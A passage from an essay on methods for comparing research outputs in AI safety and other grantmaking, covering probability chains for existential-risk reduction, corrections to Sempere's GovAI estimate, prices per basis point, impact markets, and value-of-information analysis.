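A committee could do this with a third output. Suppose everyone agrees that a certain dataset is equally valuable whether *r* is 0.5 or 8. Members judge that if *r* is 0.5, a research year is worth one dataset and a report half a dataset, and that if *r* is 8, a research year is worth half a dataset and a report four datasets. On average, a research year is then worth 0.75 datasets and a report 2.25, so *r* is effectively 3 and B wins by 34.5 to 27. Anyone who disagrees can dispute the claim about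 the dataset. A commenter on *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* calls for this kind of openness, writing that the valuation across possible worlds "must be explicitly stated, and hopefully justified".

With *r* equally likely to be 0.5 or 8, A has the higher expected value only if a research year is worth more than four times as much when *r* is 0.5 as when it is 8. Committee members may be able to agree on whether the difference is that large even if they can't put a figure on either value.

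## Converting outputs into changes in existential risk

A funder that uses basis points of existential risk as its common scale has to estimate how much each output lowers the risk. The most direct method is to list the events that must happen before an output makes a difference, estimate the probability of each event given the ones before it, and multiply the probabilities.

### A chain for each output

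The figures below are invented. They assume that AI poses an existential risk of 10% this century, or 1,000 basis points.

| Step | One research year | One policy report |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a new safety method (or a new rule) that would not otherwise exist in time | 1% | 2% |
| Chance that AI developers use the method (or obey the rule) | 20% | 30% |
| Share of the risk that this removes | 1% | 1% |
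| Level of the risk, in basis points | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected reduction, in basis points | 0.02 | 0.06 |

A report removes three times as much risk as a research year, so *r* = 3. Programme B removes the most risk, at 0.92 basis points, compared with 0.72 for A and 0.54 for C. A critic can see which estimate to dispute. For example, if developers would obey only 20% of such rules, a report removes 0.04 basis points, *r* falls to 2, and A and B remove the same amount of risk.

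Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Governments may adopt new rules mostly when the public is alarmed about AI, and an alarmed public may also press developers to obey them. The chance of compliance would then be higher for a rule that has passed than for rules in general.

An output can also affect existential risk by several routes, and each route needs its own chain. A report that changes no rule may still persuade a company, and writing it may train its author. An evaluator who models only the most obvious route will underestimate the output's effect, perhaps by more for reports than for research years.

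### When the level of risk cancels out

Both columns of the table are proportional to the assumed risk from AI, which is 1,000 basis points (10%). Someone who put that risk at 1% would get 0.002 basis points for a research year and 0.006 for a report, but *r* would still be 3. Two funders can therefore disagree tenfold about the risk and still rank A and B the same way.

The level of risk no longer cancels when the outputs act on different dangers. If the reports concern pandemics, and pandemics pose a risk of 3%, the same chain gives each report 0.018 basis points. *r* is then 0.9, and A comes out ahead by 0.64 to 0.42. B comes out ahead only if the risk from pandemics is more than two thirds of the risk from AI. Dangers can differ by far more than this. On Toby Ord's figures, cutting the risk from climate change by 1% removes ten times as much existential risk as eliminating the risk from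 asteroids.

A second exception arises when an evaluator states one effect as a share of the risk and the other in percentage points. If a report removes 1% of the risk and, regardless of how large the risk is, a research year removes 0.02 basis points, then doubling the risk doubles *r*.

Forecasts of nuclear war show how much disagreement can cancel out. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, surveyed 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045, and how much six policies would change it. The median expert put the chance at 5% and the median superforecaster at 1%. The table gives the median estimated reductions in that chance for three of the policies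 and for all six together.

| Policy | Experts: share of risk removed | Superforecasters: share of risk removed | Experts: percentage points | Superforecasters: percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network | 25% | 15% | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| Reviews of accidental launch risks | 20% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| AI risk assessment | 20% | 7% | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| All six policies | 50% | 42% | 2 | 0.3 |

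The two groups differ by a factor of less than 3 on the share of risk removed, but by factors of 5 to 13 on the percentage points removed. Most of the disagreement in percentage points matters little for choosing between two nuclear policies, but a good deal for choosing between nuclear policy and AI research.

The last row also provides a rough check on whether risk reductions can be added together. The experts' median cuts for the six separate policies add up to 94%, yet they expected the whole package to remove only half the risk. The superforecasters' cuts add up to 43%, almost the same as their figure for the package. The check is rough because medians need not add up even when every individual's answers do, but the gap in the experts' figures suggests that they expected the policies' effects to overlap. The effects of Programme B's twelve reports could overlap too, in which case 12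 × 0.06 is too high.

### Sempere's estimate for GovAI

Sempere tried a chain on a real organisation, GovAI, in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*. He offered it as an alternative to the comparisons his participants had made. The chain has four steps and concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

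1. There is a 12% chance that someone builds AGI before 2030.
2. If so, there is a 30% chance that this happens in Britain.
3. If so, there is a 90% chance that the builder is the AI company DeepMind.
4. GovAI's work raises the chance that this goes well from 50% to 55%.

Sempere reported that GovAI reduces existential risk by about 0.081%, or 8.1 basis points. But 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 is 0.162%, exactly twice his figure, so he probably also multiplied by the initial 50%. That would be correct if GovAI raised the chance of a good outcome by a twentieth, from 50% to 52.5%.

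The fourth step is the least certain. Sempere based it mostly on the move of Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, to DeepMind as head of long-term strategy and governance. He called this method "very crude" and could imagine a better estimate of the improvement being anywhere from below 0.5% to above 5%.

He then replaced the single numbers with ranges: 1% to 30% for AGI before 2030, 10% to 50% for Britain, 80% to 100% for DeepMind, and 0.1 to 10 percentage points for the improvement. With these ranges he reported 0.52%, or 52 basis points, about six times his first figure. He wrote that nobody should be surprised if such estimates vary by about an order of magnitude.

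The second figure also appears to be a calculation error. If each range is a 90% interval of a lognormal distribution, cut off at 100%, the averages are about 9%, 25%, 89% and 2.6 percentage points. Their product is about 0.052%, a tenth of what Sempere reported. With both calculations corrected, the estimates are 16.2 and 5.2 basis points, so the second is about a third of the first. Most of that difference comes from the fourth step, where he noted that he had changed his mind.

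The sixfold gap is therefore poor evidence of how uncertain GovAI's effect is. A factor-of-ten error is easy to miss here because few people have any sense of whether a research centre should reduce existential risk by 5 basis points or 52. Readers can find the error because Sempere wrote down every step.

The corrected gap probably understates the uncertainty, since both estimates use the same chain. Neither includes any benefit from GovAI if AGI arrives after 2030, or is built in another country or by another company. Even within the chain, Sempere's ranges imply a median of about 1 basis point, with a 90% interval from roughly 0.06 to 20. The average is five times the median because it depends heavily on the few cases in which every step goes well.

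An error can change the ranking of A and B only if it affects one output more than the other. If the estimate for reports is six times too high and the estimate for research years is correct, *r* drops from 3 to 0.5 and A ranks above B. But if both chains include the chance of AGI before 2030, an error in that step changes both programmes' totals by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

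### A worker's share of the field

A calculator for AI safety careers, which an American undergraduate published in 2026, instead starts with an estimate of how much risk the whole field removes and gives each worker a share. With the default settings, someone who graduates in 2029 has about 3.6 working years before AGI arrives. New researchers count as 0.3 of an average researcher for the first two years and 0.7 for the next two, so the graduate contributes about 1.7 quality-adjusted researcher-years, out of roughly 15,000 for the field.

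The calculator also assumes a 0.75% risk of AI catastrophe and a 5% cut in that risk each time the field's cumulative research doubles. It then counts only 30% of the graduate's contribution, because someone equally good might have taken the job. The student reports a benefit of $13.6 million, valuing each life saved at $4,000 and assuming about 90 billion present and future people are at stake. Dividing the benefit by $4,000 and then by 90 billion gives a cut in risk of about 0.0004 basis points.

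Several of these assumptions are weak. The student attributed the 0.75% to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but a member of the group replied that its 2022 estimate was 25%. Using 25% would multiply the result by 33. The student could not say where the 0.75% came from, and now endorses the exercise only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The 5% per doubling came from a range someone suggested in an online comment, and the student acknowledged that nobody had measured it.

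Dividing a field's achievement by its size also gives the average effect of a worker, but a funder needs to know the effect of adding one more. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* allows a comparison of the two. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, or 0.01 basis points. One of the paper's models assumes that 350 people have together removed 10 percentage points of risk, an average of 286 microdooms each. Another assumes that the reduction grows with the logarithm of the workforce and would reach 20 percentage points with 100,000 people. In that model, adding one person to a workforce of 350 averts about 49 microdooms.

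Under the logarithmic model, the first 350 people remove about 10.2 points, almost the same total as in the other model. The newcomer's effect is about a sixth of the average because the first few people achieved most of the total. If the workforce is 1,100, as the student assumed, the newcomer's effect falls to about 16 microdooms.

| Estimate | Reduction, in basis points |
|---|---|
| Student's calculator, one early career, 0.75% risk | 0.0004 |
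| The same with a 25% risk | 0.013 |
| One more career, if 10,000 people would remove 10 points in a straight line from 350 | 0.10 |
| Median worker, if a tenth of the workers have 90% of the impact | 0.31 |
| One more career, logarithmic model | 0.49 |
| Average worker among 350 | 2.9 |
| One year of Paul Christiano's work, according to a participant in Sempere's experiment | 3 |

The estimates span nearly four orders of magnitude. They cover different people and lengths of time, but most of the spread comes from assumptions about the level of risk and what the field achieves. A commenter on the microdoom models raised three points that would lower the figures: the value of research has a long tail, others might have produced the same results later, and most research soon loses its influence.

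The method can also assign an exchange rate without anyone noticing. The student's figure of 1,100 workers combines about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff, so a year of policy work counts as much as a year of technical research. If a report takes six months to write, *r* is 0.5 and A wins. An evaluator could instead treat technical research and policy work as separate fields. If research has removed 100 basis points of risk with 5,000 research years, and policy work has removed 60 with 1,000 reports, the averages are 0.02 basis points per research year and 0.06 per report, and *r* is 3 again. But this requires estimating how much risk each field has removed.

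One way to estimate a field's effect on existential risk is to imagine that the field and all its past work had never existed. In a discussion of funding, one person who tried this for existential risk research as a whole said they would be at least twice as worried about AI. They found the effect on other risks harder to judge.

### Whether to attempt such estimates

Sempere had expected direct estimates of existential risk to take too much effort. By the end of his experiment, he was more convinced that people could make meaningful ones, "although at some expense". GovAI had published a clear account of how it hoped to have impact, which made his chain of estimates easier to build. Small grants often come without such an account, and writing one might take too long, though he hoped evaluators could reuse templates.

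The modellers who devised quality-adjusted research years for the Center for AI Safety chose not to convert them into changes in existential risk. They agreed that basis points of existential risk would make programmes easier to compare, but thought the conversion needed strong assumptions about how more research reduces risk. They could find evidence on how many people a programme influenced and which topics those people chose, and could get it sooner.

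Leaving out the later steps makes sense when comparing two programmes that produce the same kind of research, because those steps are the same for both and cancel. A funder choosing between A and B can't leave them out, because they differ between research years and reports.

A more general worry is that noisy estimates deserve less weight. In the discussion of microdooms, a commenter cited Holden Karnofsky, a founder of GiveWell, who argued that people should not take even unbiased expected value estimates literally. The commenter thought this applied more strongly to AI safety than to global health, where better feedback helps evaluators catch their mistakes.

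Such an adjustment can change *r*. Suppose the funder thought, before building any chains, that a report and a research year each remove about 0.02 basis points. The chain for research years gives the same figure. The chain for reports gives 0.06, but it is so speculative that the funder moves only halfway towards it on a logarithmic scale, to about 0.035. *r* is then 1.7, which makes A the better option.

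### What a basis point is worth

A and B cost the same, so the funder can rank them without knowing how much to pay for a basis point. But it needs a price to decide whether either is worth funding. Linch Zhang asked for one in *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021). He thought effective altruists should fund projects with reliable estimates of about $100 million per basis point, and perhaps $300 million if the project was urgent. At $1 billion he leaned against funding for the time being but thought research was worthwhile, and well above $10 billion he was against funding. Other respondents used quite different methods.

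| Method | Price per basis point |
|---|---|
| Asking which trade would feel acceptable in either direction | $25 million to $50 million |
| Working back from a guess at how cost-effective existing grants are | $34 million to $340 million |
| Estimating how much risk would rise if effective altruists lost $2 billion | $154 million |
| A "very rough gut estimate" | $1 billion |
| Counting people alive today, at $5,000 per life saved | $3.5 billion |
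| Converting Open Philanthropy's "last dollar" figure of $200 trillion per world saved | $20 billion |
| Adding future generations, discounted at 3% to 5% a year | $70 billion to $333 billion |

Some of these methods estimate how much a basis point is worth, and others estimate how cheaply a movement with limited money can buy one. The two can differ, just as a person dying of thirst might value a bottle of water at everything they own but should still pay only the shop's price. Effective altruists had perhaps $50 billion in total, so they could not have paid $333 billion for a basis point however much they valued it. The $20 billion figure is narrower than it seems because it came from an estimate for speeding up responses to new pathogens. A commenter also explained that Open Philanthropy meant it to be conservative.

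In 2022, Zhang added that his numbers were off-the-cuff and "very not robust", and that he now saw more reasons to raise them than to lower them. He worried that others would base large decisions on them. Sempere had already used them to value GovAI at $7.2 billion to $72 billion. That calculation put GovAI's effect at 0.72%, which matches neither of Sempere's earlier figures. The corrected effect of 5.2 basis points would be worth $520 million to $5.2 billion. Sempere had called GovAI an outstanding opportunity because its budget was much smaller than his estimate of its value, and that reasoning probably still holds after the correction if one accepts the chain.

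Prices also provide a check on the worked example. B removes 0.92 basis points for $1 million, or about $1.1 million per basis point. This is around 90 times cheaper than Zhang's threshold of $100 million, so the invented chains are probably too optimistic. If every reduction were a hundred times smaller, B would still beat A, but B would cost about $109 million per basis point and A about $139 million. A funder willing to pay up to $120 million per basis point would fund B and reject A.

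The value of a basis point also depends on what happens afterwards. One respondent to Zhang's question points out that lowering a yearly risk from 0.02% to 0.01% is worth much more than lowering it from 50.1% to 50%, because in the second case civilisation would soon end anyway. A commenter on the microdoom models notes that two people could agree on how much a project lowers risk over a given period, while one thinks it averts 100 times as many microdooms because they expect the dangerous period to end 100 times sooner.

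### Conditional forecasts

Forecasters can estimate some of the steps between a research output and a change in existential risk. Williams and colleagues asked forecasters how much each nuclear policy would help and how likely governments were to adopt it, with and without $500 million for a nonprofit to promote it. Multiplying the median answers gives a rough estimate of what the money would achieve.

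| | Network: experts | Network: superforecasters | Reviews: experts | Reviews: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of adoption without the money | 15% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Chance of adoption with the money | 25% | 18% | 30% | 10% |
| Share of risk removed | 25% | 15% | 20% | 10% |
| Level of risk, in basis points | 500 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| Expected reduction, in basis points | 12.5 | 1.2 | 15 | 0.3 |

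On these figures, the experts should prefer to fund the reviews, and the superforecasters should prefer to fund the communications network. But both groups ranked the network above the reviews for funding. The contradiction may come from multiplying medians that belong to different people. Each participant's answers also give a ratio of the chance of adoption with the money to the chance without it. The experts' median ratios were 1.4 for the network and 1.5 for the reviews, and using these instead produces a tie. It would be safer to multiply each person's own answers first and then combine the results.

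These basis points concern the risk of a war that kills 10 million people, which humanity would very likely survive. Comparing them with basis points of existential risk also requires an estimate of the chance that such a war causes extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

A study of biological risk has a similar limit. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked experts to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the median expert's estimates. These were 0.3% as a baseline, 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and 0.4% if that happened with two safeguards in place: protection against misuse of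 AI models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. In that scenario, the safeguards together lower the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points. A research programme might improve the first safeguard and a policy report might bring about the second, but the combined estimate doesn't show how to divide the credit between them.

The same study gives some reason to be cautious about expert forecasts. Most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. The institute and its partner SecureBio found that a model had already done so by April 2025.

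Conditional forecasts can also mislead a funder who reads them as estimates of a study's effect on risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* concerns a trial of whether language models help people with laboratory work. Forecasters expected that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. Such a result would show that the danger was greater than people had thought. The trial would not have created that danger, and its result might lead governments to reduce it. The trial's value depends on what people do differently because of it, which a forecast based only on the result doesn't measure.

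The institute has also tried to link extinction to questions that can be checked sooner. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had AI experts draw simple networks of related questions about AI risk. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, along with the four nearer-term questions that the study found most informative. A funder that knew how a project affected one of those nearer events would have part of what it needs to estimate the project's effect on extinction risk.

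However, people may disagree about which nearer events matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* compared people worried about AI with sceptics. The questions most likely to change the worried group's minds tended to be about alignment research, while those most likely to change the sceptics' minds tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful abilities. The same research result could therefore change one group's estimate of the risk but not the other's.

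It is also hard to reward forecasters for accuracy on extinction questions, because nobody could pay them after an extinction. *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict each other's judgements. This encourages careful work if the others are also careful, but it would not penalize a mistake that everyone shares.

*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026) compares policy and technical projects together, but it measures whether influential people use the work, not how much risk the work removes. An employee of the forecasting company FutureSearch used the company's AI forecaster to estimate, for each of 18 AI safety proposals, the chance that a named outsider would take some costly action based on the work by the end of 2028, with and without the donation. Comparing the two estimates is meant to isolate the effect of the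 money, because a donor's willingness to give is itself evidence that a project is promising.

| Proposal | Outcome | Funding | Chance without | Chance with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo on taxing AI use | An official government document or proceeding cites it | $370,000 | 41% | 62% |
| Abram Demski's technical research | Two AI safety organisations or researchers adopt it | $144,000 | 22% | 33% |
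| AI Safety Camp | Recognised AI safety organisations or researchers adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% |

Per $1 million, the memo gains about 57 percentage points, Demski's research 76 and the camp 200, though none of the three applicants asked for that much. These figures can't be used to rank the projects because they measure different outcomes. The memo would reduce risk more per dollar than Demski's research if an official citation removed more than about 1.35 times as much risk as two adoptions. The FutureSearch employee acknowledges that uptake is only a proxy and that the AI did not contact the applicants. The forecasts cover an early step between each project and a reduction in risk, and a funder would still have to estimate the later steps.

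### When a project might increase the risk

The chains so far assume that every output helps or does nothing. One reader of the student's calculator objected that much past safety research had probably done harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. The reader also thought that research on current systems might crowd out work on more powerful ones. The student suggested allowing a 90% chance that each doubling of the field lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%, which averages to an 8% reduction. The reader was unsure about the numbers and thought it more important for people to explain why earlier work had backfired and how they would avoid the same mistake.

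Another commenter pointed to a model from Rethink Priorities. By default, it assigns a small AI misalignment project a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and a 70% chance that any effect it does have is good. If good and bad effects are equally large, the expected benefit is 40% of what it would be if every effect were good.

Applying the same discount to both outputs leaves *r* at 3. If this uncertainty applies only to research years, each removes 0.008 basis points on average and *r* rises to 7.5. If it applies only to reports, *r* falls to 1.2 and A ranks higher. A one-in-six chance that a report does as much harm as it would otherwise do good is enough to lower *r* to 2.

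If each research year increases the risk by 0.02 basis points, A raises it by 0.48 basis points in total and C by 0.42. C is then better than A, even though A has more of both outputs. B still lowers the risk, by 0.52 basis points.

Policy work can also increase risk. One of the nuclear policies in the survey would stop an American president from launching nuclear weapons without anyone else's approval. 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters thought this would increase the risk, because it might slow decisions in a crisis and weaken deterrence.

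### What a basis point leaves out

A reduction in existential risk measures how much less likely a catastrophe becomes, but not how good the future will be if there isn't one. Zhang's definition sets the threshold at half of the future's possible value, so a policy that raised the future from 49% to 51% of that value would count as preventing an existential catastrophe, but one that raised it from 60% to 90% would not.

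To include the quality of the future, write ρ for the existential risk and *V* for the average value of the future if no existential catastrophe happens. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the expected value of the future is

(1 − ρ)*V*.

Lowering ρ by one basis point adds 0.0001*V* to the expected value of the future. If ρ is one in six, Ord's estimate for this century, raising *V*, the value of the future if humanity survives, by 0.012% adds the same amount. B's lead over A is 0.20 basis points, so it would disappear if A's research also raised *V* by 0.0024%. Nobody can measure an improvement that small, and a funder who compares research only by basis points of risk treats it as zero.

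The formula also assumes that all existential catastrophes are equally bad. Zhang's definition covers both extinction, which leaves none of the future's value, and the worst possible futures, which he puts at −100%. The worst futures fall twice as far short of the best possible future as extinction does, but reducing the risk of either by a basis point counts the same.

Some people are mainly concerned about futures that contain enormous suffering, which they call s-risks. *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks* asks why we should expect safety work to make such futures less likely. One answer is that avoiding existential catastrophe gives humanity a better chance of thinking carefully about what to do next, though it comes with a warning that people who have built careers in AI safety are probably biased towards believing their work helps.

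Attitudes to risk might even reverse the value of survival. *Longtermism, risk and extinction* discusses an argument, based partly on risk aversion, that people should support work to hasten human extinction rather than prevent it. A respondent accepts part of the argument but denies that it holds regardless of whether the donor is risk-averse. In the respondent's view, someone who cares only about total happiness has no reason in principle to adopt other people's caution, even if the decision affects those people. A funder's position in this dispute can change whether they want to reduce extinction risk at all.

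The size of the future matters less for choosing between A and B. *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* gives six estimates of the value that would be lost in an extinction, and they cover an enormous range. If both programmes only reduce the risk of extinction over the same period, that value multiplies both totals, so it cancels when we compare them.

It stops cancelling when one of the programmes also has benefits of another kind. If A's research led to a cheaper vaccine, or B's reports prevented a war that would have killed 10 million people, a count of basis points would include those benefits only so far as they affected existential risk. To give them further credit, the funder would have to decide how many lives saved now are worth one basis point.

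## Money and better decisions as common scales

Money is the obvious candidate for a scale that covers both lives saved now and existential risk, but a dollar figure for a policy report could mean what it cost to produce, what somebody would pay for it, or what people gain by acting on it. Martin, Nakamura and Soloveichik (2024) discuss the same problem for capital in general, writing that an asset's market price, the past investment in it less depreciation, and its discounted future benefits are equal only under restrictive conditions. Research seldom meets these conditions because most of it is never put up for sale.

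### What the research cost

National accounts, the statistics behind figures such as GDP, put a dollar value on research every year. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis counted $1,003 billion of investment in research and development for 2023. As Guci, Medeiros and van Duym (2025) explain in *Concepts, Data, and Methods*, a guide to the bureau's experimental R&D statistics, the bureau values research that an organisation does for its own use at its production cost, and research done for a client at what the client pays.

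Under the international rules of 2008, the value of research is in principle the future benefit that its owner expects. According to Australia's statistics bureau, ABS (2009), more than 90% of business research there is for the organisation's own use, so it has no market price. Statisticians therefore value research by its costs instead, including the cost of research that failed. Britain's ONS also uses the "sum of costs", and the UN Statistics Division describes the 2025 revision of the rules as applying this method more consistently.

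Valuing research at its cost is a sensible way to measure how much of an economy goes into research, but it doesn't help a funder choose between programmes, because every programme yields exactly one dollar of research per dollar spent, however badly it does. Programmes A, B and C each cost $1 million, so each counts as $1 million of research. C ties with A even though C has fewer research years and fewer reports.

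A funder could instead apply a standard price to each output. Suppose a research year usually costs $30,000 and a policy report $90,000. A's outputs are then worth $1.08 million, B's $1.38 million and C's $0.81 million. This shows that B produces its outputs for less than the usual cost. But B comes out ahead of A only because the ratio of the two prices sets *r* to 3. If new software cut the cost of writing a report to $30,000, *r* would fall to 1 and A would come first, although the reports would be just as useful.

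Cost accounts also leave out most of what other people gain from research. When a breakthrough in one class of drug leads other companies to develop competing drugs, the accounts record their gain only if money changes hands. ABS also decided not to count pure basic research by governments and universities as investment, because anyone can generally use it for free. That rule is reasonable for deciding who owns an asset, but a funder who used it to value research would give no credit to work that benefits everyone.

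### What somebody would pay

Willingness to pay is the most that a person or organisation would give up to get something. Researchers can ask people for it, which is how the grantmaking survey arrived at $125,000 per researcher and Zhang at his prices for a basis point, or they can infer it from what people buy, which is called revealed willingness to pay. *Five steps for quantifying speculative interventions* describes revealed willingness to pay as an instant and easy way to convert all units into money, though less elegant than the alternatives, and warns that it may capture biased or suboptimal choices.

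A purchase also gives only a lower bound on what the buyer thinks something is worth. A foundation that pays $50,000 for a report presumably values it at $50,000 or more, but might have paid $5 million. Dividing the price of a report by the price of a research year therefore gives the foundation's *r* only if the foundation was close to declining both purchases.

What a buyer would pay also depends on their budget. Suppose a ministry would pay up to $200,000 for a policy report, and a small charity would pay up to $20,000 for a research year that would do as much good. Comparing the two sums sets *r* to 10, but the correct rate is 1. Using one buyer's figures for both outputs avoids this problem, but the result then depends on that buyer's mistakes. If the ministry overestimates how many officials read reports, *r* will be too high.

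Ozzie Gooen, who took part in Sempere's comparisons of research documents, is among those who have suggested using "enlightened" willingness to pay instead. This is an estimate of what someone would pay if they had thought more and had more information. Suppose a ministry pays $60,000 for each report but would pay only $20,000 if it knew how few of its officials read the reports. Its enlightened willingness to pay is $20,000 per report.

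Estimating what a better-informed buyer would pay removes some of the buyer's errors, but not the influence of the buyer's budget, and it introduces the errors of whoever makes the estimate. The evaluator must also specify how much the buyer is imagined to know. A ministry that knew everything would pay nothing for a report that wasn't going to change any law, even if commissioning it had been a good bet. And working out what a better-informed ministry would pay requires much of the evaluation that the price was meant to replace.

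### Paying for finished work

Another approach is to buy research after it is finished, when its quality is easier to judge. In an impact market, authors sell shares in the good that their project has done, and a funder who likes the result buys them. Investors can also fund the work by buying shares early, hoping to resell them to the funder later. Dawn's *Summer 2022 EA Forum Contest* describes a first test of such a platform, in which the organisers bought shares in posts on the Effective Altruism Forum.

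The organisers left out the early investors for legal reasons. They accepted posts from May 2022, before the contest was open for new work, and posts that people wrote for it in June. They expected about 40% of the entries to be new, but only 3 of the 20 valid submissions (15%) were. They were fairly sure that the contest had caused those three.

To set the prices, the organisers first had to compare the posts. Dawn tried the app from Sempere's experiments but stopped using it because the ratios it was supposed to elicit were already clear, if imprecise. The judges put their ratios into a spreadsheet, normalised them and averaged them. They then set the price level by asking how much money and time it would take to commission a post as good as the best ones, using Rethink Priorities' early budgets and outputs as a guide. They offered to buy 20% of each post they wanted to reward, because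 that roughly used up their budget.

Most authors accepted. One negotiated a higher price, and another had said in advance that she wouldn't sell. The organisers excluded a post that might have done slight harm, and made no offer for some others that seemed worth too little to justify the trouble.

The prices added little information about what the posts were worth, because the ratios between them were the judges' own relative values and their overall level was a replacement cost. Dawn also thinks a funder should be free to bid $1 million for a project it values at $10 million, since one aim is to get good work cheaply. A low price could then mean either that a project did little good or that its authors bargained badly.

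Early investors would add a forecast of what the funder will pay. If they thought a project had a 10% chance of selling for $100,000 and was otherwise worthless, they would pay up to $10,000 for all its shares. That forecast might be accurate, but it would include any mistake they expected the funder to make. A share's price also can't fall below zero. A project with an even chance of doing $100,000 of good or $200,000 of harm would do more harm than good on average, yet its shares would be worth $50,000 to investors who expected to be paid for the good and not charged for the harm.

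Early investment might still help with the contest's main disappointment. Dawn argues that authors who could have done the work without funding would have no reason to sell shares cheaply beforehand, so an early sale suggests that the money made a difference. The contest couldn't test this argument.

### Value of information

Research can also be valued by the decisions people make after it. Value of information analysis compares the payoffs they can expect with and without a study.

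Write *U*(*d*, θ) for the payoff of decision *d* when the unknown facts are θ. Without more research, the best one can do is choose the decision with the highest expected payoff. If one could learn θ first, one could choose the best decision for each θ. The expected value of perfect information is the difference:

EVPI = E[max *U*(*d*, θ)] − max E[*U*(*d*, θ)],

where each maximum is over the possible decisions. Real studies produce data *y* that only narrow down θ. The expected value of sample information is

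EVSI = E[max E[*U*(*d*, θ) | *y*]] − max E[*U*(*d*, θ)],

where the outer average in the first term is over the data the study might produce.

Suppose doctors must choose between an old treatment and a new one. There is a 60% chance that the new one gives each patient 30 more healthy days than the old, and a 40% chance that it gives 20 fewer. On average it gives 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 10 more, so without research they should use it. With perfect information they would choose the old treatment if the new one was worse, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is 0.4 × 20 = 8 healthy days per patient.

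Now suppose a trial would identify the better treatment 80% of the time, whichever it is. There is a 48% chance that the new treatment is better and the trial favours it, and an 8% chance that it is worse and the trial favours it anyway. Following the trial's result therefore gives an average gain of 0.48 × 30 − 0.08 × 20 = 12.8 days, which is 2.8 more than without the trial. The same calculation works for other kinds of study.

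| Study | Chance of identifying the better treatment | Value, in healthy days per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | 100% | 8 |
| Trial | 80% | 2.8 |
| Review of existing papers | 70% | 0.2 |
| Survey of doctors | 65% | 0 |

The survey is worthless here because doctors would do better to use the new treatment whatever the survey found. The same is true of any study that is right less than about 69% of the time. The trial is worth 14 reviews. Nobody had to guess that ratio directly, but somebody had to estimate how reliable each study would be. Doubling the number of healthy days at stake would double every value in the table, so the ratio would stay at 14.

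These values aren't additive. If the errors in two such trials were independent, the second would add only 1.6 days to the 2.8 from the first, so a funder can't value ten trials of the same treatment at ten times the value of one.

The total value of information depends on how many patients face the choice. *Image-guided navigation for locally advanced primary and locally recurrent rectal cancer* uses the yearly number of Dutch patients, 1,384 with advanced primary tumours and 250 with recurrent ones, over ten years. If information were worth the same to each patient, its total value would be about 5.5 times as high for the larger group. *Cost-effectiveness of direct surgery versus preoperative octreotide therapy* explains that the total expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is an upper limit on the expected benefit of any study. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on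 the Value of Information* describes how researchers can compare a study's value with its cost when deciding whether to fund it and how to design it.

### A cost study and an outcomes study

Woods, Schmitt and colleagues (2020), in *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research*, compare two quite different studies of an HIV self-testing programme in Malawi. One would measure the programme's cost per person, and the other would measure what share of the people it targets receive a diagnosis. Both would inform the decision whether to run the programme.

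They measure the payoff in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted, where a DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Money spent on self-testing can't go to other HIV services, so they subtract one DALY for every $500 the programme costs. On existing evidence, the programme averts about 108,000 DALYs after this subtraction, so it is worth running, but either study might show that it isn't.

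| | Outcomes study | Cost study |
|---|---|---|
| Programme not worth running if | Under 5% get a diagnosis | Cost exceeds $9.98 per person |
| Chance of this | 33% | 33% |
| Value if results came at once, in DALYs | 41,740 | 89,375 |
| Value if the programme runs during the study | 12,376 | 66,380 |
| Value if the programme waits for the study | −19,869 | 66,996 |

The studies are equally likely to change the decision, but the cost study is worth about twice as much because it might prevent losses about twice as large. Once Woods and colleagues allow three years for the outcomes study and one for the cost study, the ratio rises from 2.1 to 5.4. The negative figure means that the benefits lost while waiting three years for the outcomes study exceed the value of its results. All these values are upper limits, because they apply only if a study removes every doubt about what it measures.

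The comparison needs no exchange rate between cost studies and outcomes studies, but it does depend on the $500 figure. If we instead use $138 per DALY, an estimate for general health spending in Malawi, both studies become worthless, because even optimistic results would not justify the programme and so could not change the decision.

### Nine cancer trials

Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, tried the method with the executive committee of SWOG, a cancer trials network sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute. The committee scores proposals from 1 (best) to 5 and sends the good ones to the institute, which makes the final funding decision. Between February 2015 and December 2016, members scored nine proposals both before and after seeing estimates of the value of the information each trial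 would produce.

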